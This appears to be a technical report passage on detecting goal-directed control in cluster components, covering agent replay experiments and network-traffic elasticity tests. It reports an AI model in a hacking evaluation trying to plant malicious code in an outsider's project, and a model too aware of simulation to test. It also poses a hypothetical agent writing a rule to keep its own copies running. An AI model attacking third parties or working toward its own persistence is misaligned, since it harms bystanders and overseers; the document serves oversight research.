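In a *replay*, engineers run a recorded situation again with one fact changed. They give a hash router the same request identifier but report a longer queue at server 7. If it still picks server 7, queue length didn't affect the choice. For a language-model agent, they restore its full context, change the response time from 380 to 150 milliseconds, and let it choose again. Its tools return simulated results, so nothing it does in the replay reaches the real cluster.

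A language model may act differently on each run, so engineers need many runs with and without the change. If the agent undoes the release in 18 of 20 unaltered runs but only 2 of 20 altered ones, the response time clearly affected its decision. The unaltered runs also test the replay. If few of them reproduce the original action, the saved state may be incomplete, or the action may have been a rare choice.

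*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how AISI used this method on the most serious behaviour in its July 2026 incident. During a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They condensed its history into a summary, as long-running agents do when their work no longer fits in their context.

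The researchers then added facts to the summary that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model resumed its task with simulated tools and up to 50 turns. Even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they kept all 16 and added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

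Järviniemi and colleagues added the facts in random combinations, so the study doesn't measure each fact's separate effect. The prohibition, however, was a single addition to an otherwise complete set, and it reduced the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. With only 25 runs, a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent would fit that result. In this situation, the model's behaviour depended heavily on an explicit prohibition but did not detectably depend on evidence that its target was real.

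Replay works only if the model treats the simulation much as it would the real situation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. The same problem could affect replays of an operations agent, especially if the simulated tools' response times don't fit the rest of the record.

### Expected results for the five components

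The following results are reasoned expectations based on how each component in the invented cluster works, not measurements.

| Component | Effect on later states | Offsets disturbances to | Changes method if its action backfires | Best predictor of its choices | Fact that changes its choice in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Large | Nothing | No | Rule: first in, first out | Order of arrival |
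| Router | Large | Nothing | No | Rule: hash | Request identifier |
| Cache | Large | Nothing | No | Rule: least recently used | Order of past requests |
| Autoscaler | Large | Load | No | Rule: scaling formula | Load reading |
| Operations agent | Varies | Response time | Usually | Objective: under 200 ms | Response time, or the tools it has |

The effect column barely distinguishes the components. The autoscaler is the easiest to misjudge, because an analyst who stopped after the second test would group it with the operations agent. The agent's row is the least certain, because a language model may repeat a failed repair several times, or follow a written procedure so closely that a rule predicts its choices better than the objective does.

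### Five copies of the same agent

Suppose an analyst notices that the cluster always runs five copies of the operations agent. Over a month, 40 copies crash or are removed by engineers, and each time a new copy starts within a minute. A restart rule in the configuration sets a minimum of five copies, which would explain the pattern. But no engineer remembers adding the rule, the file has no change history, and the agent has permission to edit it. The agent might have written the rule to keep its own copies running.

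Starting a copy changes response time by less than a millisecond, so this behaviour ranks near the bottom by effect. The analyst investigates it anyway because nobody assigned the number of copies to the agent. The 40 replacements show that something controls the number, and the restart rule is enough to account for them.

Later that month, a migration renames the command that starts a copy. The rule sends the old command 25 times in an hour, and the number of copies falls to three. The agent spends that hour working on a slow database and does nothing about the missing copies. This is some evidence that the agent isn't trying to keep five copies running, but nothing in its saved context shows that it had seen the number of copies.

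Comparing a rule with an objective adds little, because "start a copy when there are fewer than five" and "keep five copies running" predict the same actions except during the failed hour, which the analyst has already accounted for.

The engineers then replay the agent from its saved state on a quiet afternoon, with four copies running and the configuration file in its context. In 20 runs the file contains the restart rule, and the agent leaves it alone. In another 20 runs the rule is missing. The agent reports the shortage to the engineer on call in six of these and restores the rule in one. Restoring the rule in one run out of 20 isn't reliably different from never restoring it, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent.

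Finally, the engineers delete the rule on the live cluster and restart missing copies by hand after ten minutes. Over the next 12 losses, the agent restores neither the rule nor a copy. It might still do so sometimes. If it did so after 22 per cent of losses, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no restorations in 12.

The engineers conclude that the restart rule almost certainly held the number at five and that the agent probably wasn't pursuing that number. They can't rule out that the agent would restore the rule in perhaps one such situation in five, though even then it might only be repairing what looked like a damaged file. They can no longer find out who wrote the rule. They put the rule under their own control, withdraw the agent's permission to edit the file, and begin recording every change and who made it. They end the inquiry because further tests of the agent would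 be unlikely to change those decisions.

### Tests on known controllers

To learn how often a procedure like this gives the wrong answer, engineers need to try it on components whose workings they already know. Goyal and colleagues did something close to this with a test that classifies network traffic as *elastic* or *inelastic*. Elastic traffic speeds up when it detects spare capacity and slows down otherwise, as a TCP sender with plenty to send does. A stream with a constant rate is inelastic. The test classified traffic correctly more than 85 per cent of the time under a wide range of conditions.

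The sender can't observe the other traffic directly, so it estimates that traffic's rate z from its own:

z = μS / R − S,

where μ is the capacity of the link, S is the rate at which it sends and R is the rate at which its data arrives. Suppose a busy link carries 100 megabits a second. If the sender transmits 40 and 33.3 arrive, the other traffic must be sending about 80. In their tests, the median error of this estimate was 1.3 per cent.

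The sender then pulses its own rate and divides the strength of z's oscillation at the pulse frequency by that of its strongest oscillation at nearby higher frequencies. Goyal and colleagues classed traffic as elastic if this ratio was 2 or more. The median ratio was about 1 for purely inelastic traffic and about 10 for purely elastic traffic.

The 2018 results for each kind of sender are more informative than the overall accuracy. The test classified four common congestion controllers as elastic and constant streams as inelastic. It missed PCC-Vivace, which reacts too slowly to follow pulses a fifth of a second long. The test detected it with longer pulses, but these put more data into the network at once and could cause congestion.

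The test also classed a sender with a *fixed window* as elastic. Such a sender keeps a set amount of data in transit and sends more only when an acknowledgement arrives. It slows down with the network without ever adjusting its window, just as 50 clients slow down when each waits for an answer before sending another request. A TCP sender with little to send looks inelastic because its congestion controller isn't limiting it. The test therefore detects whether traffic responds to capacity, which is useful evidence of control but doesn't prove it.

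This method probes live traffic. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) instead used stored records to study how often congestion controllers compete for capacity on the internet. They searched a month of public speed-test data for sudden changes in a transfer's speed. Of 9,894 transfers, 5,761 had too few data points to analyse, another 4,008 had been limited at some point by the application or the receiver, and 90 appeared to use mobile networks, which left 35. They concluded that passive data couldn't settle the question and proposed active probing based on the pulse method.

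Some passive methods do work for a narrower task. *DeePCCI* (2019) identifies which congestion-control algorithm a sender uses from the arrival of its packets alone. But all the candidates are controllers, so this doesn't show that a method can distinguish controllers from fixed rules.

Validating the tests on a cluster's stored logs would require recordings for which it is already known whether a given component controls a given variable. The answers have to be for pairs of components and variables because an autoscaler, for example, controls load but not response time. The recordings should cover plain hash routers, queue-balancing routers, self-tuning caches, and systems that resist disturbances only because they have spare capacity. They should also cover the same language model in two roles, once told to restart a server whenever an alarm sounds and once told to keep response time low.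 Otherwise a test might succeed just by recognising a language model's style.

The recordings would need to include disturbances of different speeds and, for each component, at least one occasion when its usual action began to backfire. Researchers should hold out some whole clusters for the final scoring, because recordings from different hours on the same cluster have too much in common. They should also report results for each type of component, as Goyal and colleagues did, since a good average could hide a complete failure on slow controllers.

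Researchers could use the same recordings to find out how much detail a log needs. They could shift the clocks, delete entries or replace 15-second readings with five-minute averages, then run the tests again. If a test still worked on the five-minute averages, engineers could store one-twentieth as many readings for it.
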